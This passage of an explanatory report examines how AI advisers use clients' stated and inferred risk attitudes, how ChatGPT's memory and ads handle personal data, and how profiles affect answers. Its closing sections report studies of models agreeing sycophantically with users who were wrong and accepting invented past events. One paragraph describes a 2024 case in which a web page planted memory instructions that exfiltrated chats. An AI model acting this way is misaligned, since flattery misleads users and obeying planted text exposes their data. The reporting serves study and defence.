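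That "should" depends on four assumptions. The answer has to be attitude plus noise, with the noise unrelated to the attitude or to the facts in the profile. The model's advice has to vary linearly with the answer and the facts. The retest correlation has to measure reliability. The model's response to an answer described as reliable has to reflect the model's actual standard for how attitude should affect advice, which nobody can verify from outside. A model might ignore the added line, or treat it as an instruction to give the answer more weight.

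The assumption about the retest correlation is the easiest to doubt, because any real change of mind between 2007 and 2009 makes the answers look less reliable than they were. The excess shrinks as the assumed reliability rises:

| Assumed reliability (ρ) | Weight on the answer (λ) | Movement of advice relative to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (two-year retest) | 0.33 | 2.4 to 3.3 times |
| 0.57 (six-month retest) | 0.46 | 1.8 to 2.4 times |
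| 0.68 (average of stated risk measures in the Basel–Berlin study) | 0.59 | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
| 0.80 (above any known single question) | 0.75 | 1.1 to 1.5 times |

In the last row, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is statistically indistinguishable from the benchmark. The models probably overreact to the answer, but how much is uncertain. The raw swings don't depend on any of these assumptions.

### Willingness without capacity

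A model could give a client's stated risk tolerance the right weight and still advise badly if it ignored how much the client can afford to lose. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) examined this using 1,000 invented clients whose age, income, savings, debts, dependants, investment timeline and stated risk tolerance varied independently. Four OpenAI models built a portfolio for each client from 20 products. Ross and Lo then trained simple statistical models to predict those portfolios from the client's details, and measured how much each detail contributed to the prediction.

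Stated risk tolerance carried 88 per cent of the weight in GPT-4o's allocation to stocks and 55 per cent in the newer GPT-5.4's. Income contributed very little. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse: a decision that should rest on many factors comes to rest on one or two. It is hard to spot by reading the advice, since each recommendation sounds sensible and may even mention the client's circumstances.

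Forcing the models to search the web helped unevenly. In GPT-4o's allocation to cash, the weight on risk tolerance fell from 82 to 42 per cent, but the weight for stocks was still 81 per cent. Searching also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients.

There is no agreed figure for how much weight risk tolerance deserves, so 55 per cent isn't wrong in itself. The percentages also depend on the invented clients, among whom a 25-year-old was as likely as a 70-year-old to have large savings. Ross and Lo claim only that no reasonable rule would rest on one input alone. GPT-4o comes close to failing even that standard. GPT-5.4 does better, and for cash it relies most on the client's liquid assets, which indicate capacity for risk.

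Newer models may still neglect wealth. When Bakshi and colleagues warned Mistral Large 4 that the risk answer was unreliable, the part of its advice that varied with age doubled, while the part that varied with financial assets barely changed. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* posed one portfolio problem to leading models across 21 countries and found that they did not account for a household's balance sheet even when the prompt stated it.

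The advice can still improve on what people do unaided. Choukhmane and colleagues found that following GPT-5.2's recommendations would bring people closer to standard economic theory, with more people owning diversified funds, fewer stocks in old age and larger savings buffers. Early chatbots also gave mixed results. The UZH Department of Finance reports that Hens and Nordlie compared risk profiles from ChatGPT and Bard with bankers' profiles and found no significant difference in about half the cases, but the chatbots often relied on simple rules and missed important details.

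Advice that is good in general could still fail Ingrid if she resigned. Her capacity for risk would fall, but her answer to the risk question might stay the same, and an adviser that relied mostly on that answer would not adjust her portfolio.

### Warning the model or asking the client

The simplest way to steady the advice is to tell the model that clients' answers are noisy. Bakshi and colleagues added a line saying that about 4 in 10 people choose a different statement when asked again a couple of years later. This reduced the average swing by 4 to 9 points for six of the seven models, but it had the bad side effect of moving everyone towards a middling portfolio. Clients who had said they would take no financial risk now got 22 per cent in stocks on average, up from 4 per cent, while clients with the two boldest answers got 6 to 8 points less.

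Asking more questions should work better in principle. If several questions measure the same attitude and each has its own independent noise, averaging the answers raises reliability, just as averaging several posts raised the stable share of a Reddit user's scores. By the same formula, Spearman–Brown, three questions with a reliability of 0.47 each reach 0.73 together, and it takes five to pass 0.8. Averaging three would also raise λ from 0.33 to about 0.6, so the adviser could safely respond more strongly to what the client said.

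The questions have to measure the same thing. Bakshi and colleagues added each client's answers about how likely they were to buy a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. The swings shrank, but the differences between clients shrank by about as much, and the average share of stocks fell by 6 to 12 percentage points. The extra answers had made the models more cautious with everybody. Nobody has yet run this audit with a proper multi-question scale.

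A human adviser who noticed that Ingrid's answer had changed would ask her why. Bakshi and colleagues scripted this exchange for 200 of the households. Each model saw the client's previous answer and a new one that differed by one level, and the adviser asked whether the difference was a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. In one script the client replied that she had picked the wrong statement and her old answer still held. In another she said she had changed her answer deliberately.

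| What the adviser did | Movement after a mistaken answer | Movement after a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Advised at once | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| Advised at once, with the warning about noise | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| Asked one clarifying question | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

The warning reduced the response to mistakes and to real changes equally, because nothing in the prompt distinguished them. The clarifying question removed nearly all of the unwanted response to mistakes but kept the response to real changes. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so the benefit came from the information rather than the conversation.

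These figures are a best case. The researchers supplied the question, and the scripted clients knew exactly what they wanted and said so clearly. The question offered "uncertainty" as a possible explanation, but no scripted client chose it, and a real person whose answer has changed may well say she doesn't know. The test shows that the models can use a clear reply, but not how often they would ask without being prompted or how often they would get a clear reply.

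### Advisers that gather preferences by conversation

Instead of using the questionnaire, an adviser could find out what a client wants by talking to her. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 people, who each played invented investors based on short written descriptions. A chatbot built on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model, interviewed them about their preferences, and a human financial expert interviewed a few participants for comparison.

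With an investor who liked growth and healthcare, the chatbot and the expert each got 78 per cent of the preferences right. With a cautious investor who wanted steady income, the chatbot got 82 per cent right and the expert got 89. With a risk-taking investor, the chatbot got only 53 per cent right, little better than chance, while the expert got 89.

The transcripts suggest that the chatbots' errors with the risk-taking character came from its other preferences rather than its liking for risk. The character also preferred undervalued companies and cyclical industries (those that rise and fall with the economy), and participants mixed up these terms or contradicted themselves. When they were unsure, the model sometimes recorded preferences they had never expressed. Ingrid could have the same trouble if an assistant asked her whether she preferred value or growth stocks.

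Participants then discussed four stocks with the chatbot and ranked them, and Takayanagi and colleagues compared the rankings with an expert's. The average correlation was 0.11 without a profile, 0.48 with a profile that had captured most of the participant's preferences, and −0.23 with one that had not, so a bad profile steered people towards the wrong stocks. The groups were small, and a current model would probably interview better. More worryingly, participants rated the personalised and unpersonalised advisers about equally on most measures, including trust, so their satisfaction would not have alerted an operator to a bad profile.

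*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes an interviewer that tracks its uncertainty about how a client would rank the available portfolios. It starts with 200 candidate descriptions of the client, each with a probability and different weights for matters such as risk tolerance and fees. Each candidate implies a ranking σ of the portfolios. The remaining uncertainty is *H* = −Σ *P*(σ) log *P*(σ), where *P*(σ) is the combined probability of the candidates that imply that ranking. The system estimates how much each possible question would reduce *H*, asks the one with the largest estimated reduction, and adjusts the probabilities after the reply. If a highly ranked portfolio breaks a rule the client set earlier, the system can ask about the contradiction.

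This directly addresses the failure in Takayanagi's study, because a confused reply would ideally leave *H* high and prompt another question. But Tiwari and colleagues tested the system only on simulated investors, and people's confusion is harder to simulate than their preferences. The system also starts from patterns in survey data, such as cryptocurrency owners' tendency to tolerate more risk. This lets it ask fewer questions, but it treats a new client as typical of her group until her answers outweigh that assumption.

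### Correcting a client or overruling her

Suppose Ingrid says she will take no financial risk, and people of her age and income usually accept some. The case for discounting her answer is that answers like hers often come from a bad week or a misread sentence. If the adviser takes every such answer literally, many people will hold no stocks for 20 years by mistake and never learn what it cost them. Across all clients, estimates that use λ are closer to people's true attitudes than their raw answers are.

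The case against adjusting a client's stated willingness to take risk is that this willingness is hers to judge. Her age, income and savings affect her capacity for risk, but Bakshi and colleagues point out that using them to adjust her answer assumes the adviser can estimate her willingness better than she can. A correction that is right on average will always be wrong for a client who really is as cautious as she says.

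This objection applies to the formula as well as to the crude warning. If Ingrid's facts predict a 2 and she answers 1, the estimate of 1.67 would lead GPT-6.1 Sol to recommend about 18 percentage points more in stocks than her answer alone would imply, as large a change as the warning caused when it moved the recommendation from 4 to 22 per cent. The formula is better justified, and its adjustments roughly cancel out across clients, but the result for her would be much the same.

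If her answer reports how she feels about risk, it contains error and should be given less weight. But she may mean it as an instruction not to put her money in stocks. In that case there is no error to correct, and an adviser who disagrees should say so openly and let her decide. The survey question does not distinguish between these readings, which is the strongest reason for asking a follow-up. If she gives the same answer after hearing what it will probably cost her, the statistical argument for overriding it is weak. Her capacity to bear losses is separate from her attitude to risk, and an adviser can reasonably refuse to recommend investments that risk losses she could not afford, however bold she feels.

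### What carries over to inferred attitudes

An assistant that infers Ingrid's attitude to risk from her chats has less information than a survey question would give it. The closest evidence comes from *How people know their risk preference* (Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues, 2020), in which more than 3,000 Germans rated their general willingness to take risks and briefly described what they had been thinking of. Nine readers then guessed the ratings from these descriptions. Their guesses correlated with the ratings at 0.27 and tended towards the middle, so cautious people looked bolder than they were and bold people more cautious. The readers also wrongly took vague writing as a sign of caution.

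With a correlation of 0.27, if a client's inferred score is one standard deviation above average, the best estimate of their own rating is only 0.27 standard deviations above average. The texts had a median length of ten words, and a language model with months of chats might do better. But people wrote these texts specifically to explain their attitude to risk, which users rarely do when asking an assistant for help with everyday tasks.

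A model that reads people's explanations better may not solve the problem if their reasons depend mostly on the decision in front of them. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, asked 86 people to choose between pairs of lotteries and explain each choice. The reasons a language model identified in these explanations favoured the chosen option 95 per cent of the time. Yet a profile of one person's usual reasons predicted that person's other choices with 65.1 per cent accuracy, the same as a profile of everyone's usual reasons. Knowing which reasons people gave for a particular lottery raised accuracy to 76.3 per cent. Lotteries are artificial and each person made only 20 choices, but the result is a reason not to infer a lasting trait from Ingrid's explanation of one decision.

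If an operator inferred her risk attitude from what she does, such as how often she checks her pension, it would largely be measuring something different from what her answers measure. Bagaïni and colleagues found correlations of about 0.1 or less between people's self-reported willingness to take risks, their reports of how often they take particular risks, and their behaviour in tasks.

The same-person audit works well here too. An operator could infer Ingrid's risk attitude once from her spring chats and once from her autumn chats, keep her age, income and savings fixed, and compare the resulting recommendations. A large difference would show that the profile is too unsteady to base financial advice on.

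A small difference between two inferred scores would prove less than one between two stated answers. λ is valid only if the noise is independent from one occasion to the next and unrelated to the facts about the client, and inferred scores are likely to break both conditions. Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI for Finance*, found that models' scores of a client's appetite for risk shifted with country or gender, which should not matter. Choukhmane and colleagues traced two-thirds of the gap between the stock shares recommended to men and women to differences in how they wrote their prompts, and the remaining third to gender labels on identical prompts. If a system mistook Ingrid's writing style for timidity, it would do so in both spring and autumn, so the two profiles would agree, ρ would look high, and the formula would give the error more weight. The operator therefore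 also has to compare inferred scores with what clients say when asked.

An operator can heavily discount an inferred risk attitude without overruling Ingrid, because she never stated it. Letting the inference outweigh something she did state would be much harder to defend. A clarifying question is still the best remedy. She can't correct a guess she doesn't know about, but a confident explanation of it may persuade her that it is right, as happened to a participant in Yun's study of values. The assistant should therefore ask how she would feel if her £40,000 fell to £30,000, and only then tell her what it has inferred.

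## Deciding what to store and who may use it

Ingrid's remark in March about feeling sick over her pension may have no effect after she closes the chat, or it may shape the advice she gets in October. That depends on whether the assistant stores what it inferred from her remark. Once the inference is stored, the operator can use it for other purposes, and other people may get hold of it.

### How ChatGPT's memory works

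OpenAI's ChatGPT was the first major assistant with a memory, and Google and Anthropic have since added one to Gemini and Claude. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version of ChatGPT's memory, launched in April 2024, kept a list of short notes called saved memories. The model wrote these notes during the conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". It could also save information without being asked if it rated that information as useful for later.

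In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that writes a description of the user from many past chats, so no single message has to trigger an entry. A January 2026 update improved the recall of old chats and listed them as sources (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*, 2026). In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a stronger version of dreaming, with a summary page that users can read and correct. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a summary sorted into categories such as work, hobbies and travel.

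The background process also revises old entries. "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. This works well for facts with dates. "Felt sick about her pension in March" has a date too, but if the process has condensed it to "anxious about money", the entry no longer has a date to indicate when it should expire.

OpenAI evaluates memory on how well it carries facts forward, follows preferences and stays current. The evaluation doesn't check whether conclusions about a person are correct, so an assistant could do well on all three and still be wrong about Ingrid's personality.

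*Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page, lists several sources for personalisation besides past chats: saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. If Ingrid connects her email, the assistant could treat a worried message from her sister as evidence about Ingrid.

### What users can see and delete

Users can read the summary, correct it, or ask ChatGPT what it remembers. A list of sources may also appear under an answer. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary can omit details and that the list may not include every factor that shaped a response. So Ingrid could find nothing objectionable in her summary and still get answers that depend on something she never saw.

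Deleting information is more complicated than reading it, because the same fact can sit in several places.

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Deletes a chat | The chat leaves the history | Any saved memory made from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that entry | The original chat, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
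| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Turns memory off | Ordinary personalisation from memory stops | Past chats, which can supply new memories if the user turns it on again |
| Starts a temporary chat | The chat creates no memories | Existing memories, which the chat can use unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" |

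To remove every record of her bad days in March, Ingrid would have to check the summary, the saved memories, her regular and archived chats, her files and her connected apps. Even with memory off, OpenAI may make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

"Don't mention this again" is the control most likely to mislead users. A user who selects it may be tired of hearing about her anxiety, or she may want the assistant to stop acting on it. If ChatGPT stopped mentioning the anxiety but kept recommending cautious investments because of it, she would lose her best clue that it was still influencing the advice. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a reviewer could test for it by comparing the advice before and after the control is selected.

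### What ChatGPT had saved about 65 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT's saved-memory feature had written about real users. Its data came from a collection described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026), for which 300 people used their right of access under European data protection law to get their ChatGPT histories and then donated them. The memory study covered 80 of these people, mostly in the United States and Europe, and found 2,050 entries belonging to 65 of them. The entries came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages, or about one entry for every eleven messages.

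Only 84 entries, or 4 per cent, followed a message that asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. Dash and colleagues conclude that the system initiated the other 96 per cent. They detected requests by searching for words such as "remember", "store" and "save". The search probably missed some requests, because the words they list are English and 30 of the 65 people mostly wrote in other languages. But even if five times as many entries had followed a request, ChatGPT would still have initiated four in five.

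Fifty-two per cent of the entries contained psychological information, but this does not mean that half the entries were intimate. The category covered seven kinds of mental state, and by far the most common was desire, which included ordinary preferences. One entry recorded that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". Another was counted as knowledge because it noted that someone had not known what a Gantt chart was.

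Dash and colleagues consider desires and intentions more durable than emotions, and infer that ChatGPT favours lasting information, as OpenAI intends. They did not check whether the stored entries stayed true. An entry such as "Wants reassurance about leaving her job" would count as a desire but might be out of date within days.

A language model, GPT-4o, also labelled 28 per cent of the entries as containing personal data, such as names or economic circumstances, and 7 per cent as containing specially protected data, most often about health. These labels are unreliable, since researchers who checked 100 entries by hand agreed with the model on 74 per cent on average. If a person and the model disagree on 26 per cent of entries, the shares they label positive can differ by up to 26 percentage points, so a human count of entries with personal data could in principle lie anywhere from 2 to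 54 per cent. Agreement on the psychological labels averaged 93 per cent, which gives a narrower range of 45 to 59 per cent. These ranges are worst cases, since errors in opposite directions usually cancel to some extent.

OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says the company trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details, such as health, unless the user explicitly asks. Yet about 140 of the 2,050 entries (7%) concerned health, while only 84 entries of any kind followed a detected request. Unless the labels are badly wrong, ChatGPT saved dozens of sensitive details without being asked. OpenAI's current memory page warns only that sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it.

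The study's most reassuring figure, that 84 per cent of the memories were "directly grounded" in what the user had said, measures word overlap. On average, 84 per cent of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's history. That history included earlier memories, so an entry could score higher by repeating a previous one. When entries were compared only with the message that triggered them, the overlap was 47 per cent.

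Word overlap can also miss errors of meaning. A user who asked for "bands like Nirvana" got the entry "User likes Nirvana", which shares most of its words with the request but adds an assumption. A better test used GPT-4o to judge whether each entry followed from the history. It rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. People had an average of 32 entries each, so roughly three entries per person would have had little or no visible support.

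All the participants were regular users recruited through a research platform, with at least 100 conversations each. The data predate the January 2026 redesign. The researchers counted only notes that ChatGPT had written with its saved-memory tool and could not see the background process's inferences.

One of their experiments suggests that wider collection would produce entries from far more messages and might slightly increase the share of entries with psychological or sensitive content. They trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and applied them to messages that had produced no note as well as to those that had. The share of entries with psychological content rose from 52 per cent to between 55 and 59 per cent, and the share with sensitive content rose from 28 per cent to between 32 and 35 per cent.

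Dash and colleagues propose a tool that rewords messages before the user sends them. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 messages, human readers judged nearly all the rewordings more private, and the answers remained useful about 90% of the time. Rewording suits questions that have a general answer. It would help Ingrid much less, because whether she can afford to resign depends on the details the tool would remove.

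An operator could also store what a user said, with its date, instead of the conclusion drawn from it. "Said on 4 March that her pension made her feel sick" is easier for Ingrid to dispute than "anxious about money", and a model can reinterpret it in light of what she says later. The drawback is that her own words would reveal more to anyone else who obtained them.

### Who else can see a profile, apart from advertisers

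The operator is the first party that may use the record for more than answering the user. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to use personal data for research and new features. When the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, the company may also train models on a personal account's chats and remembered information. Cox's 404 Media article *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number* (2026) refers to an earlier investigation by the outlet, which found that contractors on an OpenAI project called Lily were reading real users' prompts.

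OpenAI already bases at least one decision about users on what it infers about them. It estimates whether they are under 18 from signals such as their stated age, when they use ChatGPT and what they discuss, and it shows no ads to those it identifies as minors.

Ingrid should also consider whose account she is using. The administrators of a business account can access its users' content. If her employer, the college, provided the account, it could read her questions about resigning. And if OpenAI were sold or merged, personal data could pass to a new owner with different plans for it.

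An assistant can disclose stored information during an ordinary conversation. With memory on, ChatGPT may add remembered details to a web search, and OpenAI gives location and dietary preferences as examples. A search for "index funds for nervous investors" could also reveal part of a user's psychological profile to the search provider, although this kind of leak is a possibility and not a documented case.

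### What OpenAI may use to choose an ad

OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026) and had added eight more countries, including Britain, Brazil and Japan, by August. It then announced ads in 31 European countries (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). Only users on the Free and low-cost Go plans see the ads.

Reports from that August seem to contradict each other. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, wrote that ChatGPT did not use memories of earlier chats to pick ads, "at least not yet". In Brazil, Teixeira (2026), in *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização*, reported that it did use chat history to personalise them.

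The difference is regional. Pogorelec's account matches OpenAI's notice to users in Europe, quoted in PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads*: "To begin, ads will not be personalised". According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, personalised ads are not yet available in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Elsewhere, past chats and memory can influence which ads a user sees if their settings allow it.

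| Region and setting (Free and Go plans) | What OpenAI may use to choose an ad |
|---|---|
| European Economic Area and Switzerland | The current chat and limited context, such as general location and device type |
| Elsewhere, "Personalize ads" off | The current chat and basic context, such as location and language |
| Elsewhere, "Personalize ads" on, "Past chats and memory" off | The above, plus how the user has interacted with ads |
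| Elsewhere, both settings on | All of the above, plus past chats and memory |

Britain falls under "elsewhere" in this table, but OpenAI's European privacy policy also covers it and requires consent for personalised ads. If Ingrid is on the Free plan and has agreed to them, her remark in March could help select an ad in October. If she hasn't agreed, OpenAI may still show her ads based on the current chat. Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reported in June that OpenAI would show ads only to people who had opted in, but the policy of 24 August requires consent only for personalised ads.

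Memory could also influence ads indirectly. When personalised ads are on, OpenAI can use the current chat, "including personalized model responses", to choose ads. Suppose Ingrid switches off "Past chats and memory" for ads but leaves memory on for answers. ChatGPT might then write an answer that reflects her fear of losses, and the ad system might match an ad to that answer. OpenAI doesn't describe this happening, but its wording doesn't rule it out.

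It is documented that OpenAI may use memory to choose ads in much of the world, but nobody has shown that it targets people by personality or attitude to risk. OpenAI refers to "select signals" from a user's wider activity without listing them, and the donated histories show that saved memories can include fears and wishes. OpenAI's exclusions mainly concern placement, barring ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Conversations about money are not excluded, and approved financial companies may advertise, so an investment firm's ad could appear under the answer about Ingrid's £40,000. Experiments are needed to show whether matching the ad to her fears would make it more persuasive.

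OpenAI states that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and do not influence its answers. If that is true, advertising can exploit a user's profile without biasing the assistant's advice.

### What advertisers receive and what they send

Advertisers do not get the profile. OpenAI gives them totals, such as views and clicks, and says it never shares chats or memories with them. They can still influence who sees an ad by describing the intended audience in a "context hint". OpenAI uses the hint to guide matching but does not require an exact match. Cox bought two ads in ChatGPT to find out how this works, and described the intended audience as people asking about privacy, among other things.

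Advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI compares with its users. An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matches to show an ad only to people on a list. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* says that advertisers can bid up to ten times as much for people on a list, and that OpenAI usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Create campaigns for ChatGPT* advises against using these lists in the European Economic Area and Switzerland while personalisation is unavailable there.

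The 25,000 minimum makes it hard to single out one person, but an advertiser could still combine a customer list with a hint about which conversations are relevant. For example, a lender might upload its customers' addresses and describe the relevant conversations as "worrying about money". It would not learn which customers saw the ad, but it could conclude that a customer who clicked through to its website was probably worried about money. This is an inference from how the tools work, and OpenAI's advertising policies might stop a particular campaign.

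Advertisers also send information to OpenAI, whose European policy gives purchase data as an example. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reports that the American policy of 30 April covers the same practice and also lets OpenAI share user information with marketing partners for ad targeting elsewhere. The statement "We never sell your data" does not rule out such sharing.

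*ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (Buchodi, 2026) describes how OpenAI could link a user's visits to other websites to their ChatGPT account. ChatGPT sets a cookie containing an identifier that OpenAI's server links to the account. When the user later visits an advertiser's website that carries OpenAI's tracking code, the browser can send OpenAI that identifier along with details of the page. Buchodi reproduced this on a phone and examined traffic from 936 advertisers' trackers.

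Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) points out that no one observed the final match, on OpenAI's own servers. A match would not be surprising, since OpenAI's policy provides for receiving such data. Supposing that the browsing data ends up in ChatGPT's memory is a much bigger step. OpenAI says that viewing or clicking an ad adds nothing to memory, and Buchodi's evidence does not contradict this.

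Meta went further than OpenAI by announcing in October 2025 that, from December, it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its other services, such as Facebook and Instagram. It left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea at first, and said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target ads. Google told Gemini users in 2025 that it did not use their chats to show them ads and would tell them if that changed. Both companies' statements are about a year old and may be out of date, since OpenAI went from having no ads to serving them in 40 countries in less time.

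### Courts and thieves

OpenAI's policy lets it disclose personal data to authorities when the law requires it and in other cases, including when OpenAI decides "in our sole discretion" that somebody has broken its terms. A subpoena can require the company to keep data that a user has asked it to delete. In 2025, in *The New York Times*'s copyright case, an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those of many users who had nothing to do with the dispute.

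A memory summary is easier to search than a chat history because it is short and organised by subject. If Ingrid had a dispute with her college, its lawyers might find one sentence in the summary about her plans to leave more useful than a year of messages. That sentence might also be the model's interpretation, and a court could mistake it for something she had said.

The summary would be convenient for a thief for the same reason. Someone with Ingrid's password could ask ChatGPT what it knew about her and learn within a minute that she had savings, was unhappy at work and panicked about losses, which is most of what a fraudster would need for a convincing investment scam.

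An attacker without the user's password can also exploit memory. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made the Mac app send the user's later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI blocked that way of sending data out. An operator could make ordinary theft harder by asking for the password again before displaying the summary, but an intruder already logged in could still ask the assistant for advice and work out much of the profile from its answers.

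## Tailoring answers without flattering, narrowing or misjudging the user

Once Ingrid's profile is in the prompt, it can affect every word of the answer, and nothing marks which lines are relevant to her question. The line "Values independence" should affect advice about resigning but not an explanation of income tax, yet the model receives it in both cases and has to infer when to ignore it.

Models are often bad at this. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it computes the next one. After correcting for length, it found that models gave remembered material more than twice the weight of the user's question, though attention is only a rough guide to what shapes an answer. The memory systems' search step also kept returning entries even when the question was unrelated to anything the user had discussed before.

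Answers tailored to an inferred profile can agree with a user who needed correcting, leave out options she could have used, or mention personal details for no reason.

### Agreement where correction was due

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini in place of their usual one for two weeks. The students asked it 90 questions each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In one, the writer took a free hotel room and left a friend, who had no visa, in the airport for 17 hours. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

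Each model answered with no context, with a student's chat history, and with a memory profile of up to 20 sentences that a model had written from that history. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
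| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the user about 75 per cent of the time. Surprisingly, the short profile had a much larger effect than the full history behind it. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because the profile came with an instruction to answer on the basis of the user's personality. Two other results support this explanation. Models that could describe a student's personality accurately were not significantly more sycophantic towards that student, and three models became more agreeable even after synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user. The 45-point effect therefore combines the effects of the profile and the instruction to use it, and the instruction may account for most of it.

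The baselines are less reliable than the increases. Reddit's readers judged the original posts, but the study used versions that ChatGPT had cut to 100 words, with romantic partners changed to friends. In these versions, some of the people Reddit had blamed seem fairly innocent, such as the one who wanted to leave a Super Bowl party two minutes early because of work the next morning. But the dilemmas were the same in every condition, so the profile changed the verdicts.

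The students also rated how closely explanations of American policy matched their own politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini wrote these explanations with and without the student's chat history. Adding the history made no significant difference by itself. But when a model could infer the student's views very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it could infer nothing. If Ingrid only asked about spreadsheets, her assistant would have no political views of hers to mirror. It is debatable whether mirroring is a fault, since more than one trade policy is sensible and the assistant can describe the one she would like without saying anything false. But it becomes a fault if she never hears about the other sensible policies.

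Agreement is fine when the user is right, so a good test has to separate deserved from undeserved agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) built such a test in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a model write 3,298 messages in the voices of 953 invented users, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. In one message, a school pupil has built a college application essay, due in three days, around a dubious statistic about student housing and mental health, and asks whether the approach is on the right track. A grading model placed each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement, and flagged "inappropriate agreement" when a reply failed to challenge a claim that needed it.

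Fourteen models answered the messages and, with no added context, agreed inappropriately about 22 per cent of the time on average. The long conversations in the table ran to about 32,000 tokens.

| What the model received before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the same user | +6.97 |
| A profile of a very different user | +0.35 (not significant) |
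| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| A long personal conversation with the same user | +1.70 |
| A long personal conversation with a different user | +2.2 |
| The user's profile, then the technical conversation | +2.42 |
| The user's profile, then their own long conversation | +3.53 |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, which hardly ever agreed wrongly, and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The profile's effect fell from 6.97 points to 2.42 − (−1.45) = 3.87 after the technical conversation, and to only about 1.8 after the user's own conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that either the text in between dilutes the profile or the conversation has already revealed what the profile contains. The technical conversation revealed nothing about the user, so the fall to 3.87 looks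 like dilution, and repetition may account for the further fall to 1.8. If so, Ingrid would be most exposed to inappropriate agreement on the first question of a new chat, when nothing separates it from her profile.

A matching profile probably mattered so much because the model that wrote the messages was told to find something in each user's description that would make disagreement awkward, such as a political identity or pride in being logical. Only a matching profile shows that detail to the answering model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the effect is likely to be smaller in ordinary use, because the invented users express themselves more clearly than real people. Their grader was also strict. On 299 replies that three of the researchers also labelled, it agreed with the majority 92 per cent of the time, and in all 24 disagreements it had flagged a reply that the majority had passed.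 This inflates the rates more than the differences between conditions.

Inappropriate agreement depended more on the user's tone than on the profile. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages when users signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement, and with 14 per cent when users invited it.

Memory can also make an assistant more likely to accept claims about events that never happened. Hu and colleagues had users refer to invented events as if the assistant knew about them. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting these false memories was 68 out of 100 without a memory system and between 22 and 27 with one. If Ingrid wrongly believed that she had already told the assistant about a rent reduction, the assistant might plan her budget around the lower rent.

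### Where the readiness to agree comes from

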